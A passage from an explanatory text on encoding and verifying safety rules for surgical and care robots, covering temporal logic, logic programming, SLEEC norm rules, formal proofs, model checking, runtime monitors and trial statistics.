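2. The lower third of the gallbladder is free of the liver.
3. Two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder.

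Most bile duct injuries in this operation begin when the surgeon misidentifies a duct. According to *Analysis of Failure to Achieve the Critical View of Safety*, the surgeon mistakes the common bile duct, the main channel from the liver to the intestine, for the cystic duct and cuts through it. The patient may then need repeated procedures and complex reconstruction, and may die earlier. Once the three conditions hold, the two remaining structures should be the cystic duct and the cystic artery.

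The number of injuries that the critical view of safety prevents is less certain than its reputation suggests. Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge*, state that it prevents over 97% of major injuries when surgeons apply it properly, and cite a 2003 study by Way and colleagues. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, instead cite that study as showing that most injuries follow a misidentification rather than a technical slip. A check would not prevent all of the injuries that begin with a misidentification, because a surgeon can also misjudge the check.

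A randomised trial could settle the matter, but it would need about 31,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3 major injuries per 1,000 operations to 1.5. Comparing past operations is easier but misleading, because surgeons obtain the view more often when the gallbladder is easy to remove.

Surgeons also follow the rule less often than they could. Alapatt and colleagues cite studies in which surgeons could achieve the view in 90 to 95% of operations, and others in which they did so in only 10 to 15%. They attribute the gap to subjective assessment and overconfidence.

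### The rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order in time. Let *cut* mean that the robot is cutting the cystic duct or artery, *view* that someone or something has just confirmed the critical view, and *clips* that the clips are on. "No cutting until the view is confirmed and the clips are on" could then become

¬*cut* W (*view* ∧ *clips*).

The sign ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". W stands for "weak until". The part on its left must hold at every moment until the part on its right becomes true, or for the whole operation if the right-hand part never does. The ordinary "until" of temporal logic, U, also requires the right-hand part to become true eventually, so a surgeon who sensibly abandoned the operation before then would break a rule written with U.

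The definition of *cut* also matters, because surgeons have to cut through fat and fibrous tissue to obtain the view. A ban on all cutting would make that impossible.

Even with these choices, the formula has two faults. Its ban ends for good at the first moment when *view* and *clips* are both true, so the robot could still cut if a clip later slipped off. It also lets the robot put the clips on before anyone confirms the view, although a clip on the wrong duct can already do harm. A better version uses two rules:

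G(*clip* → O *view*)

G(*cut* → (*clips* ∧ O *view*))

G means "at every moment", → means "if … then", and O means "now or at some earlier moment". The new term *clip* is the action of placing a clip, and *clips* is the state of having the clips in place.

| Sequence of events | "Until" rule | Pair of "always" rules |
|---|---|---|
| View confirmed, clips placed, cut | Kept | Kept |
| View confirmed, cut, clips placed | Broken | Broken |
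| View confirmed, clips placed, one slips off, cut | Kept | Broken |
| Clips placed, view confirmed while they are on, cut | Kept | Broken |
| View never confirmed, surgeon stops the operation | Kept | Kept |

A confirmation can also go out of date as the tissue moves or bleeds. Engineers can add a time limit by writing O≤90 *view*, which requires a confirmation within the last 90 seconds.

In about one patient in ten, the gallbladder is so inflamed or scarred that the surgeon cannot obtain the critical view of safety. A robot under these rules would never clip anything in such a patient, so it needs to be told what to do instead. Nassar, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving the critical view of safety in the difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, argue that surgeons should recognise when the view cannot be obtained and know the alternatives. These include taking an X-ray of the bile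 ducts, removing only part of the gallbladder and switching to open surgery, according to *Surgical Management of a Complex High Hepatic Duct Injury*.

The exception clause should therefore change the plan and leave the ban in place. "Do not cut without the view, unless you cannot obtain it" would permit the cut in the patients for whom it is most dangerous. The cut would stay banned if the rule were instead "If the view is still missing after a reasonable attempt, stop dissecting and ask the surgeon to choose another method." A programmer would still have to define "a reasonable attempt" as something the robot can measure, such as a number of minutes.

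### Can software recognise the view?

In the formulas, *view* is either true or false, but they don't specify how the robot determines which. Researchers have tried to do this with software that analyzes the endoscope's video. SAGES, an American society of endoscopic surgeons, points out that for years researchers could not compare their results because each laboratory used its own reference labels, often from only a few raters or from non-experts.

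SAGES therefore organised a contest. Alapatt and colleagues collected 1,000 videos from 54 institutions in 24 countries, each showing the 90 seconds before the surgeon placed the first clip. Three surgeons from a pool of 20 rated each video, marking each condition every five seconds. Thirteen teams trained software on 700 videos and submitted it for testing on the other 300.

The main score was mean average precision. For each condition, the software ranks the frames by how likely they are to meet it. The score is high when the frames that meet the condition are near the top, and 100 is perfect. The winning team scored 69, compared with 59 for an existing method. The team did best on whether the triangle was clear (85) and worst on whether exactly two structures entered the gallbladder (57).

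The organisers also split the test videos by features such as country, camera maker and type of surgery, and scored each team on its second-worst group. The best of these scores was 59. *CasCVS-Net* (2026) notes that models still struggle to locate small structures, including the triangle itself.

The winning software judged all three conditions correctly in 78% of frames. Alapatt and colleagues compare this with 57% for a hypothetical expert who agrees with unanimous panels and sides with the minority whenever the panel splits. They conclude that the software is approaching expert level, but no real expert would side with the minority every time. Most frames also fail the conditions, so software can be accurate by often classifying the conditions as unmet.

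A robot needs a decision before the first clip rather than a score for each frame. Xiang and colleagues built a monitor that makes this decision. Every second, their software estimates the probability that each of the three conditions holds and multiplies the estimates. The monitor confirms the view when the product stays above a threshold for three seconds. Their stricter threshold corresponds to a product of about 0.66, so estimates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 would fall just short, with a product of 0.65.

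The usual way to choose a threshold is to limit the average rate of false confirmations, here to 10% of videos with an inadequate view. Of the 300 test videos, 238 had an inadequate view, and the monitor falsely confirmed 25 of them (10.5%), close to the target. But in 39 of the 238, one of the three raters had judged the view adequate. The monitor falsely confirmed 8 of these disputed videos, or 21%.

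Xiang and colleagues argue that better software could make this worse. As software improves, it makes fewer mistakes on plainly inadequate views, so if the threshold still allows the same 10% overall, more of the mistakes fall on disputed views. They prove this for an idealised model, but their evidence from real software is uncertain. In the final test, the less accurate of two detectors falsely confirmed 12 disputed videos, and the more accurate one falsely confirmed 8.

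Their remedy is to set the threshold so that it also limits errors on disputed videos.

| Result on the test videos | Usual threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate views falsely confirmed | 25 of 238 | 7 of 238 |
| Disputed views falsely confirmed | 8 of 39 | 2 of 39 |
| Adequate views confirmed on time | 35% | 10% |

About half of the monitor's confirmations were wrong, because inadequate views were much more common than adequate ones. Xiang and colleagues do not claim that the monitor is ready for clinical use, and their software is weaker than the contest winners'. They intend its confirmations as a second opinion for a surgeon who checks the view independently.

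For now, *view* has to mean that a surgeon has confirmed the view. A robot that also required a positive result from the monitor at the stricter threshold would refuse to clip in about nine out of ten operations where the view was adequate. But video reviews have found that surgeons often believe they have the view when they do not, so a second surgeon could check the picture before the robot clips, though this would take some time.

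### Logic programs that choose the next action

Temporal logic provides a way to check a sequence of actions, but a robot also has to find one. In answer set programming, a form of logic programming, a program called a solver searches for the sequence using a description of each action, much as Weld and Etzioni's planner does.

*Negotiation-based Human-Robot Collaboration via Augmented Reality* (2019) gives a simple example of robots moving through doors. One rule, `open(D, I+1) :- opendoor(D, I)`, means that door D is open at step I+1 if the robot opens it at step I (`:-` means "if"). Another rule forbids the robot from opening a door it isn't facing. From these rules, the solver works out that the robot must approach the door, open it and go through, in that order.

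The same notation works for the gallbladder:

```
clipped(V, I+1) :- clip(V, I).
:- cut(V, I), not clipped(V, I).
:- clip(V, I), not view(I).
```

The first line means that placing a clip on vessel or duct V leaves it clipped at the next step. A line beginning with `:-` describes a combination that must never occur, so the second line forbids cutting V while it has no clip, and the third forbids clipping without the view. Other rules would cover the remaining actions and keep each fact true until something changes it.

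If the goal is a divided duct and nobody has confirmed the view, the solver must schedule more dissection and a confirmation before the first clip. The robot can run the solver again after every action, using current sensor readings. If a clip has slipped off, `clipped` is no longer true and the new plan includes another clip. When no sequence works, the robot can stop and report which requirement it cannot meet.

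With `not`, the solver treats a statement as false whenever it cannot derive it from its facts and rules. If the detector fails and reports nothing, the view counts as unconfirmed and the robot does not clip. But if a programmer wrote the ban as `:- cut(V, I), bileduct(V)`, which forbids cutting anything identified as the bile duct, the robot would be free to cut when the detector reported nothing. The safer rule requires positive identification of the cystic duct. The two rules sound alike in English and differ only when information is missing.

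*Autonomous task planning and situation awareness in robotic surgery* (Ginesi, Meli, Fiorini and colleagues, 2020) applies answer set programming to a standard exercise for trainee surgeons, in which the robot moves rings onto pegs. The robot must make choices, such as which arm should take a ring and whether to clear an occupied peg first. The exercise leaves out much of what makes surgery hard, because the rings are rigid and easy to see, and there is no bleeding.

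Writing every rule by hand is slow, and experts forget to mention what seems obvious to them. Inductive logic programming software instead takes example situations labelled as permitted or forbidden and searches for the shortest set of rules that fits them all. It could propose the second line of the program above if given a permitted cut through a clipped duct and a forbidden cut through an unclipped one.

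The software would not discover the third line if the surgeon had confirmed the view in every example. It might also learn a false rule from a coincidence, such as that only the left arm may place clips, if no other arm placed them in the recordings. A surgeon can read the learned rules and delete one like that, which is much harder with a neural network. The software also needs examples of forbidden actions, which must come from simulation or from experts because surgeons cannot cut unclipped arteries in patients to produce them.

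### From a principle to a rule with exceptions

The rules for a care robot come less from anatomy than from how people want others to treat them. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers at the University of York developed a method for writing such rules, which they call SLEEC rules because they reflect social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, divide the work into five stages:

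1. Identify the general principles that matter for the robot's task, such as privacy, autonomy and avoiding harm.
2. Find a practical stand-in for each principle, link it to something the robot can do, and write a preliminary rule.
3. Ask which other principles the rule might threaten.
4. Look for conflicts between principles and decide which matters more in this setting.
5. Add an exception clause, then go back to stage 3 and check the longer rule.

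Users, carers, lawyers, engineers and others make these decisions together. Townsend and colleagues apply the method to a planned robot that helps people dress at home. It has cameras, a voice interface and a link to a human support team, and it can open and close the curtains.

In stage 2, following the user's instructions stands in for autonomy. The robot can recognise speech and move the curtains, so the preliminary rule is that it opens the curtains when the user tells it to. In stage 3, someone notices that the user may be undressed. The group decides that privacy matters more in that case and adds an exception. If the user is undressed, the robot leaves the curtains closed and explains why.

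The group then checks the longer rule. A person may become very upset if the robot refuses a simple request, and the robot should also avoid psychological harm. So the group adds a second exception, that the robot opens the curtains if the user is highly distressed. When several exceptions apply, the last one takes precedence.

| User's state | What the robot does when told to open the curtains |
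|---|---|
| Dressed, calm | Opens them |
| Dressed, highly distressed | Opens them |
| Undressed, calm | Leaves them closed and explains why |
| Undressed, highly distressed | Opens them |

Under the rules in the table, the robot lets a distressed user have the curtains open but refuses one who calmly insists. This is a problem because a competent adult may not mind who sees in. A third exception could let the robot comply if the user repeats the instruction after hearing the explanation. Townsend and colleagues mention another possible exception, for a room that is dark at night because the lights are off.

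Both exceptions also depend on sensing. To know whether the user is undressed, the robot probably has to point a camera at them, so protecting the user's privacy from the neighbours means losing some of it to the robot. "Undressed" and "distressed" are matters of degree, too. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes representing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A user in a loose bathrobe might count as undressed to a degree of 0.4. This describes the situation better, but someone still has to decide at what degree the curtains stay closed.

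### Finding conflicts and gaps

People from different professions write these rules, often without seeing how one rule affects another. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problems this can cause, using a prototype robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Two of the robot's rules concern emergencies.

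| Event | Required response | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke alarm | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | None |
| User on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | If the user does not assent, do not call within 4 minutes |

Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds one minute later. The smoke rule requires a call within the next two minutes, but the fall rule still bans calls for that whole time, so no robot could obey both.

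Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which always leaves the robot at least a minute to report the smoke. This removes the contradiction, but a refusal about a fall could still delay a call about a fire. Giving the smoke alarm priority would avoid the delay, and they give it priority when they describe how the working robot would apply the rules.

The fall rule has a worse fault that does not depend on any other rule. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would treat them like someone who had refused and would not call for help. The repair limits the exception to users who are responsive and do not assent. The robot would then need a new ability, such as asking whether the user is all right and recognising an answer.

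Software can find both kinds of fault. Sinem Getir Yaman and colleagues developed a tool that translates each rule into a precise description of the timed sequences of events it allows, then compares the rules in pairs. Two rules conflict if some sequence of events makes it impossible to obey both. If obeying one always means obeying the other, the second is redundant. For example, "call within 5 minutes of a smoke alarm" would be redundant given the two-minute rule.

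Nick Feng and colleagues' tool checks the whole set of rules at once. Its users also list things the robot must still be able to do and things that must never happen. If no sequence of events both obeys the rules and includes a necessary action, such as calling for help when the user is unconscious, the rules are too restrictive. If some sequence obeys every rule but includes an unwanted outcome, a rule is missing. A third rule in the prototype requires it to announce mealtimes within ten minutes, unless the user is busy, in which case it reminds them later. The rule sets no time limit for "later", so if a relative listed "the user misses the meal" as an unwanted outcome, the tool would show that the rules allow it.

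These tools depend on the information people give them. Feng and colleagues' software can show that the rules would leave an unconscious person without help, but only if someone has listed helping that person as necessary. A set of rules can also pass every check and still be unkind or unwise. The next section covers the separate problem of whether the robot's own program follows the rules.

Language models have begun to help with this work. Calinescu and colleagues describe a 2025 tool in which a model helps people understand and repair the faults that Yaman's software detects, and a 2024 paper by Feng and colleagues covers the use of such models to turn norms into requirements. Combining a language model with a formal tool is sensible because each covers a weakness of the other. The model may suggest a situation that the group forgot, but it can also propose a repair that creates a new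 conflict. The formal tool can detect that conflict, although it cannot determine whether the repair is fair to the user.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) makes SLEEC rules easier for a robot to process by translating them into a logic that standard solvers, including logic programming software, can handle. In principle, the same kind of program could plan a robot's actions and apply its SLEEC rules.

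### What the principles contribute

SLEEC rules could be seen as joining the two approaches, since they are task-level rules derived from general principles. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes exception clauses as giving priority to a principle or limiting it, depending on the context. The curtain rule fits this description, since its instruction is based on autonomy, its first exception on privacy and its second on avoiding harm.

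The principles account for the mention of curtains, which a hazard analysis limited to physical injury would have no reason to include. The record also shows which principle each clause serves, so a family that disagrees with the decision can dispute it without guessing the reasons behind it.

But the principles do not determine the rule. Townsend and colleagues write that applying a principle is never mechanical, and they deliberately leave the principles unranked, relying on the group to judge which matters more in each setting. Another group could start from the same three principles and decide that a calm adult's instruction outweighs the risk of a neighbour looking in.

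The finished robot also has no access to the principles. It can check whether the user is undressed, but it has no general instruction to protect privacy. If a visitor walks in while the user is changing, the curtain rule does not specify a response. The method has people connect principles to rules during design, but the resulting robot still follows task-level rules.

The principles contribute less in surgery, because conditions such as freeing the lower third of the gallbladder come from anatomy and experience of injuries. The method suits care robots better, because their hard decisions are more often about which value should take priority.

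### When exceptions multiply

The obvious objection is that the exceptions never end. The curtain rule began with one clause and soon gained two more, and others are easy to think of, such as a medical emergency, a fire, or a window that faces a blank wall. Townsend and colleagues quote the philosopher John Horty, who doubts that anyone could formulate a rule complete with all its exceptions, let alone learn it or reason with it. They also cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance.

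A rule with 5 true-or-false conditions has to give an acceptable result in 32 combinations, and one with 10 conditions has to do so in 1,024. The rule doesn't need a clause for every combination, because each exception overrides the clauses before it. Ten clauses can cover all 1,024, but someone has to make sure that their order gives the right result every time.

Townsend and colleagues reply that they regard every rule as a default that people can revise when they learn something new, and that they never aimed for a complete rule. The group stops adding exceptions when further work no longer increases its confidence in the rule. Calinescu and colleagues add that if the group cannot find a workable set of rules, cancelling the robot is a good outcome.

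Letting writers stop when they are confident in a rule means the rule need not be perfect, but they can be confident in a rule that misses important cases. The fall rule looked reasonable and respected the user's autonomy, so its writers could have stopped there, even though it left unconscious people on the floor. A better test for when to stop would include running the checking tools, trying the rule on unusual cases and asking people who did not write it.

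The rules will still lack some exceptions when the robot reaches someone's home, so it needs a response for situations they do not fit. The dressing robot can call its support team, and a surgical robot can hold still and ask the surgeon. This works only if the robot detects that the situation is unusual and a person can answer in time. The robot that mistook silence for refusal would not have detected a problem, because a clause in its rules appeared to fit.

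## Checking that a robot keeps its rules

Engineers check separately whether a robot follows its written rules, which is called verification, and whether those rules are the right ones, which is called validation.

Suppose a rule tells a surgical robot to keep its cautery hook at least 2 mm from the bile duct. The engineers prove that the hook never comes closer, and thousands of trials confirm it. But at the power surgeons use, heat from the hook damages tissue up to 3 mm away, so the robot can burn the duct while obeying the rule. Checking the distance again would not reveal the problem, because the hook always stays within the rule. Someone has to examine the tissue afterwards or ask a person who knows how far the heat spreads.

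Verification has its own difficulties, and engineers use several methods that differ in how much they cover and what they take for granted.

### Proving that a boundary holds

*Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* (Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues, 2013) analyses a research robot for removing tumours at the base of the skull, where the eye sockets, ear canals and major arteries and nerves lie close together (Carnegie Mellon University, 2013). The surgeon and the robot hold the tool together, and virtual fixtures keep it inside the surgical site. Each fixture is a flat plane with a safe side, and the surgeon can place as many as the anatomy requires. The robot's builders had already tested it on a cadaver.

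The robot moves the tool at a speed proportional to the surgeon's push. Within a distance *D* of a boundary, the controller slows it down. An early version slowed movement in every direction, including away from the boundary, so the designers changed the controller to subtract only movement towards it:

*v*′ = *v* − (1 − *d*/*D*)(*v* · *n*)*n*.

Here *v* is the velocity that the surgeon's push would produce, *d* is the distance to the boundary, and *n* is an arrow of length 1 that points from the boundary to the safe side. The product *v* · *n* is the speed away from the boundary, so it is negative when the tool approaches the boundary. At distance *D* the controller subtracts nothing, and at the boundary it subtracts the whole approach speed.

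Kouskoulas and colleagues wanted to prove that a tool that starts on the safe side of every boundary stays there at every moment, whatever the surgeon does. For one boundary, they wrote this as

safe → [ctrl] safe,

where [ctrl] means "after every possible run of the controller". The proof needs a model that combines the program, which acts in steps, with the tool, which moves continuously between them. In each cycle of the model, the surgeon's push starts to change in any way at all, the controller calculates a response, and the tool then moves for up to 18.2 milliseconds before the controller can react again.

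Because of this delay, a tool moving at 55 mm per second just outside a slow zone 1 mm thick can cross the whole zone in one cycle, before the controller has slowed it. Kouskoulas and colleagues therefore made the controller predict the tool's path for the next cycle and intervene early. They could then prove that, when there is only one boundary, the tool never crosses it.

With several boundaries, the proof failed and produced a counterexample. The problem can be illustrated with two boundaries that meet like the covers of a book opened to 30°, with the tip of the tool deep in the gap and almost touching both. The surgeon pushes at 10 mm per second towards the spine, parallel to the lower cover. The controller checks the lower cover first and finds nothing to correct. It then calculates that the tool is approaching the upper cover at 5 mm per second, and cancels this by adding 5 mm per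 second directly away from that cover. Most of this added movement is towards the lower cover, so the tool now heads through it at 4.3 mm per second. If the controller checked the covers in the opposite order, the tool would head through the upper one instead.

The designers knew that their formula behaved irregularly where boundaries met at acute angles, but even after the cadaver test they weren't sure whether this mattered in practice.

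The corrected controller multiplies the tool's velocity by a factor between 0 and 1 and never changes its direction. If the tip is 0.03 mm from a boundary and would come 0.09 mm closer during the next cycle, the factor is 0.03/0.09, or one third. The controller calculates a factor for each boundary and applies the smallest. The smallest factor is safe for every boundary because slowing the tool further cannot make it cross a boundary it would not otherwise have crossed. However, a tool pressed slightly towards a boundary also slows down along it, and a tool at the boundary sticks until the surgeon pulls away.

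Kouskoulas and colleagues proved the single-boundary versions with KeYmaera, a program that checks every step of such a proof. *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software* (Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides, 2013) explains a simplified version for engineers who want to use the method on other systems. The team needed a related program, KeYmaeraD, to prove the version for any number of boundaries at any angles. That proof has 140 main cases and 156,024 steps, and a laptop takes 70 minutes to check it.

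The theorem holds under these assumptions:

- The boundaries are flat, and the tool starts on the safe side of all of them.
- The controller never takes longer than its maximum delay.
- The controller knows exactly where the tool is, and the tool moves exactly as commanded.
- The tool's speed is always the same multiple of the surgeon's push. On the real robot this multiple varied, so that the surgeon could switch between fast and fine movements.
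- During a cycle, the push changes at a steady rate that the controller knows in advance.

The last assumption may not hold in practice, because a real controller has to estimate the rate from earlier measurements, and a sudden jerk of the surgeon's hand could make the estimate wrong. The proof also covers only the algorithm, so the program on the robot's computer could still contain a programmer's mistake. And the proof doesn't show that the planes are in the right place. With a registration error of 1 mm, the tool can stay on the safe side of every plane and still cut 1 mm into an artery.

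### Searching every state of a model

Engineers can usually check rules about order and permission without modeling continuous movement. They can use model checking, an exhaustive search of everything that a simplified model of the robot and its surroundings can do.

A state of the model is one combination of values for all its variables, such as "tray raised, tray empty, resident on the sofa". The model also specifies which states can follow each state. The search program, or model checker, starts from the initial state and follows every possible next step, recording the states it has visited so that it doesn't search any of them twice. If it reaches a forbidden state, it prints the steps that led there. To check that the robot eventually does something, it looks for a loop that the robot could repeat forever without doing it. The main obstacle is the number of states, which can double with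 each extra true-or-false variable.

In *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015) used a model checker called SPIN on the Care-O-bot, a home assistant robot with an arm and a tray. It works in an ordinary three-bedroom house that the University of Hertfordshire has fitted with more than 50 sensors, which detect such things as an open refrigerator door or someone sitting on the sofa. A set of 31 "if … then" rules determines what the robot does. One rule makes it lower its tray when the tray is raised and empty, with a yellow light on while it moves.

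Webster and colleagues translated the rules into a model and checked four properties:

1. If the resident sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually goes there.
2. If the resident sends it to the living-room sofa, it eventually goes there.
3. If someone has sat on the sofa for at least an hour with the television on, and the robot hasn't yet asked, it eventually goes to the sofa and asks whether they would like to watch together.
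4. If it is 5 p.m., the robot eventually registers that the resident's medicine is due.

In temporal logic, the first is G(*sent* → F *kitchen*), where F means "now or at some later moment".

The robot's rules are deterministic, so all the variety in the model comes from the resident. In the first model, the resident chose one of six options, such as watching television or doing nothing, each hour between noon and 9 p.m. To make the resident more realistic, Webster and colleagues used sensor records of a person who had lived in the house for about four and a half days.

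| How the model represents the resident | States searched per property | Time per property |
|---|---|---|
| Six options | 302,160 to 576,317 | 10 to 18 s |
| Exact replay of the first 21 hours of the records | 45,272 to 114,501 | 3 to 8 s |
| 26 activities, one at a time | 1.1 to 1.3 million | 104 to 111 s |
| 133 combinations of overlapping activities | 4.2 to 4.6 million | 848 to 872 s |

SPIN found no errors in any of the models. The replay covers only 21 hours because the complete records made the model too large for the software. A replay follows a single course of events, so it adds little to the search for errors, but engineers could compare it with what the real robot did over the same hours. A difference would reveal a fault in the model.

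Webster and colleagues conclude that each model gives some assurance that the robot is safe for one person in the house. The four properties support a narrower conclusion, because none concerns injury. The model does not represent the robot's path through a room, so it can't show whether the robot would run into anyone. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a robot that reached the kitchen an hour late would satisfy the first property. The fourth property requires the robot to register that the medicine is due, but not to tell the resident.

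The model also assumes that every sensor reading is correct and that the house has only one resident, who always agrees when the robot offers to watch television. Webster and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept on a small subset of the robot's requirements.

Surgical researchers have used model checking on the workflow of robot-guided operations. One such study left out the movement of the equipment entirely, according to Ulbrich, Schreiter and colleagues. A check like that could show that the robot never cuts before clipping, but not that the blade stays where the plan puts it. To show that, engineers would need a proof like the one for the skull-base robot. Researchers have also used model checking on robots that reason about ethical principles, as the next section describes.

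### Checking a learned controller

A person can read the Care-O-bot's 31 rules and translate them into a model. A neural network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers set during training, and usually none of them corresponds to a rule. Engineers can still calculate what the network would do over a whole range of inputs.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (Pore, Corsi and colleagues, 2021) is an early attempt to check that a surgical robot keeps its rules. In a simulated operation to remove part of a kidney, a robot had to reach a tumour hidden under fat by grasping the fat and lifting it away. A neural network learned the task by trial and error, moving the instrument half a millimetre at a time. Its reward rose as the instrument approached its target. In one version of the training, the network also lost a point whenever the instrument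 left a safe workspace or the arm touched an organ. Because this penalty was part of the objective rather than a constraint, training could discourage the network from crossing these limits but could not prevent it.

The network gives each possible movement a score and generally selects the highest. A safety property therefore has the form "when the instrument is in this region, the forbidden movement scores lower than an alternative". To check it, the software calculates the lowest and highest score each movement could receive across the whole range of inputs. If the highest score for the forbidden movement is below the lowest score for the alternative, the property holds throughout that range. If the two ranges of scores overlap, the software splits the inputs into smaller ranges and checks each one.

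Suppose a network has one input *x* between 0 and 1, and scores the forbidden movement 2*x* and the alternative *x* + 0.6. Over the full range, the first score runs from 0 to 2 and the second from 0.6 to 1.6, so they overlap. For *x* between 0 and 0.25, the forbidden movement scores at most 0.5 and the alternative at least 0.6, so this part is safe. For *x* above 0.875, the forbidden movement scores at least 1.75 and the alternative at most 1.6, so this part is unsafe. Splitting the remaining range further narrows the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs to 0.6. The network therefore breaks the rule over 40% of the range. Pore and colleagues call this percentage the violation rate.

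They checked 11 limits on the instrument's movement.

| Limit | Violation rate, trained with the penalty | Violation rate, trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Side nearest the spinal column, during the approach | 24.4% | 91.4% |
| Lower limit in the *z* direction, during the approach | 9.4% | 61.5% |
| Each of the other nine | 0% | 0 to 75% |
| Average of all 11 | 3.07% | 27.02% |

The penalty made the network much safer on average without making it noticeably worse at the task, since it exposed about as much of the tumour with the penalty as without it. Most importantly, though, the network still broke the limit on the side of the spinal column, one of the structures the workspace is meant to protect, in almost a quarter of the range. Training with only some of the limits could also make the network break the others more. One network kept perfectly to the sideways limits it had trained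 with but broke an untrained limit in another direction across the entire range.

A violation rate of 3.07% is the share of possible inputs for which the network would break a limit, not the share of operations that would go wrong. The robot doesn't meet all inputs equally often. In 1,000 simulated runs, the network trained with the penalty rarely entered the regions where it would break a limit. The rate is an upper bound on the probability of a violation, as Pore and colleagues describe it, only if the instrument is no more likely to be in the unsafe regions than anywhere else. A robot that spent most of its time beside the spine would break the limit more often than 3.07% of the time.

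The method worked because this network was small, with seven continuous inputs and one for whether the gripper was open. Dividing each of the seven into ten parts gives 10 million pieces, which a computer can handle. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains more than 150,000 numbers, so nobody could do the same for a controller that works directly from camera images. Pore and colleagues planned to run their check while the robot was working, so that it could block unsafe movements before the robot made them, and then to test the system on physical models.

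### Watching the robot while it works

A runtime monitor avoids the problem of size because it doesn't have to predict everything the controller might do. For the earlier rule against using the cautery current outside the camera's view, the monitor calculates the distance from the hook's tip to the edge of the view and switches off the current when that distance is below 8 mm. Engineers can prove that such a short program is correct, and the proof remains valid whether the commands come from a surgeon, a planner or a neural network with billions of parameters. The monitor must check commands after every other program has finished with them, run on hardware that a fault in the controller can't disable, and be able to put the robot into a safe state in time.

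Many surgical mistakes have no such simple test, because the same movement can be right at one moment and wrong at another. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Yasar and Alemzadeh, 2020) describes a learned monitor that tries to detect these mistakes using only measurements of the instruments' movement, without video. One neural network identifies the current gesture, such as pushing a needle through tissue. A second network, trained for that gesture, then classifies the movement as safe or unsafe.

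They tested it on two laboratory exercises. For suturing, they used recordings of 39 attempts on a research version of the da Vinci and labelled the mistakes by hand, finding them in 144 of 793 gestures. For moving a block, they used a simulated RAVEN II robot and introduced 651 faults into its movements, 498 of which made it drop the block or fail to release it.

| Result | Suturing | Moving a block |
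|---|---|---|
| Unsafe samples that the monitor flagged | 76% | 62% |
| Safe samples that it flagged wrongly | 27% | 13% |
| Flagged samples that were really unsafe | 68% | 65% |
| Average time of the first warning | 57 ms after the error | 1,693 ms after the error |
| Unsafe gestures flagged before the error | 44% | 28% |

The first three rows are for a monitor that is always given the correct gesture, so the complete system would probably do somewhat worse. Even so, a surgeon who sutured faultlessly would have the warning on for about 16 seconds in every minute. Surgeons who hear that many false alarms are likely to ignore the real ones.

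Yasar and Alemzadeh report that the complete monitor achieved F1 scores of 0.76 for suturing and 0.88 for moving the block, where 1 is perfect. An F1 score is high only when a detector catches most errors and raises few false alarms. The 0.88 overstates the monitor's accuracy, since its scores for detecting errors in the individual gestures of that task ranged from 0.58 to 0.73.

The warnings also came late on average. The calculation takes 2 or 3 milliseconds, so most of the delay comes from recognising the gesture and the mistake. A version that looked for unsafe movement without first recognising the gesture was less accurate, but in suturing it warned an average of 221 milliseconds before the error. The timing varied by a second or more from case to case. A late warning can still help when an error takes several seconds to do harm, but it can't stop the robot from dropping something.

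Most of the errors were minor by surgical standards, such as taking more than one attempt to position a needle or letting the needle holder leave the camera's view. Yasar and Alemzadeh did not try to determine which errors would have injured a patient. An earlier report from the same line of research, *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (2019), tested one task with a few trials by non-experts and listed safely alerting the surgical team among the unsolved problems.

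The group's newest detector adds video and short written descriptions of gestures and errors. Roodabeh, Li and Alemzadeh (2026), in *Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, report F1 scores up to 5% better than earlier methods on laboratory exercises and up to 16.6% better on recordings of real operations. They designed it for live use. One rival detector processes only complete videos. Another takes about 7 milliseconds to produce a result but needs frames from after the moment it is judging, which don't exist yet during an operation. The F1 gains are relative to other detectors, so they don't establish that surgeons could rely on the warnings.

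A learned monitor also lacks the main advantage of a small one, which is that a person can read through it and prove it correct. The learned monitor may be useful as a second layer that warns the surgeon, while a simple monitor enforces limits defined by a few measurements.

Neither kind can detect anything that its inputs don't contain. A monitor that receives only the positions of the instruments cannot detect that a smoothly placed clip is on the wrong duct. If the monitor and the controller use the same faulty position sensor, both will be wrong in the same way.

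### What failure-free trials establish

Engineers can also run the robot many times and count the failures. Unlike a proof, a trial on the real machine includes the effects of worn gears, slow software and anything else nobody thought to model. The more trials the robot completes without a failure, the stronger the evidence that it keeps its rules.

Suppose the robot fails in a proportion *p* of operations and each trial is independent of the others. The probability that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, set this probability to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

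*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If the true failure rate were higher than the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, a clean run of *n* trials would happen less than 5% of the time. For large *n*, this *p* is roughly 3/*n*. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

| Trials without a failure | Exact upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
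| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
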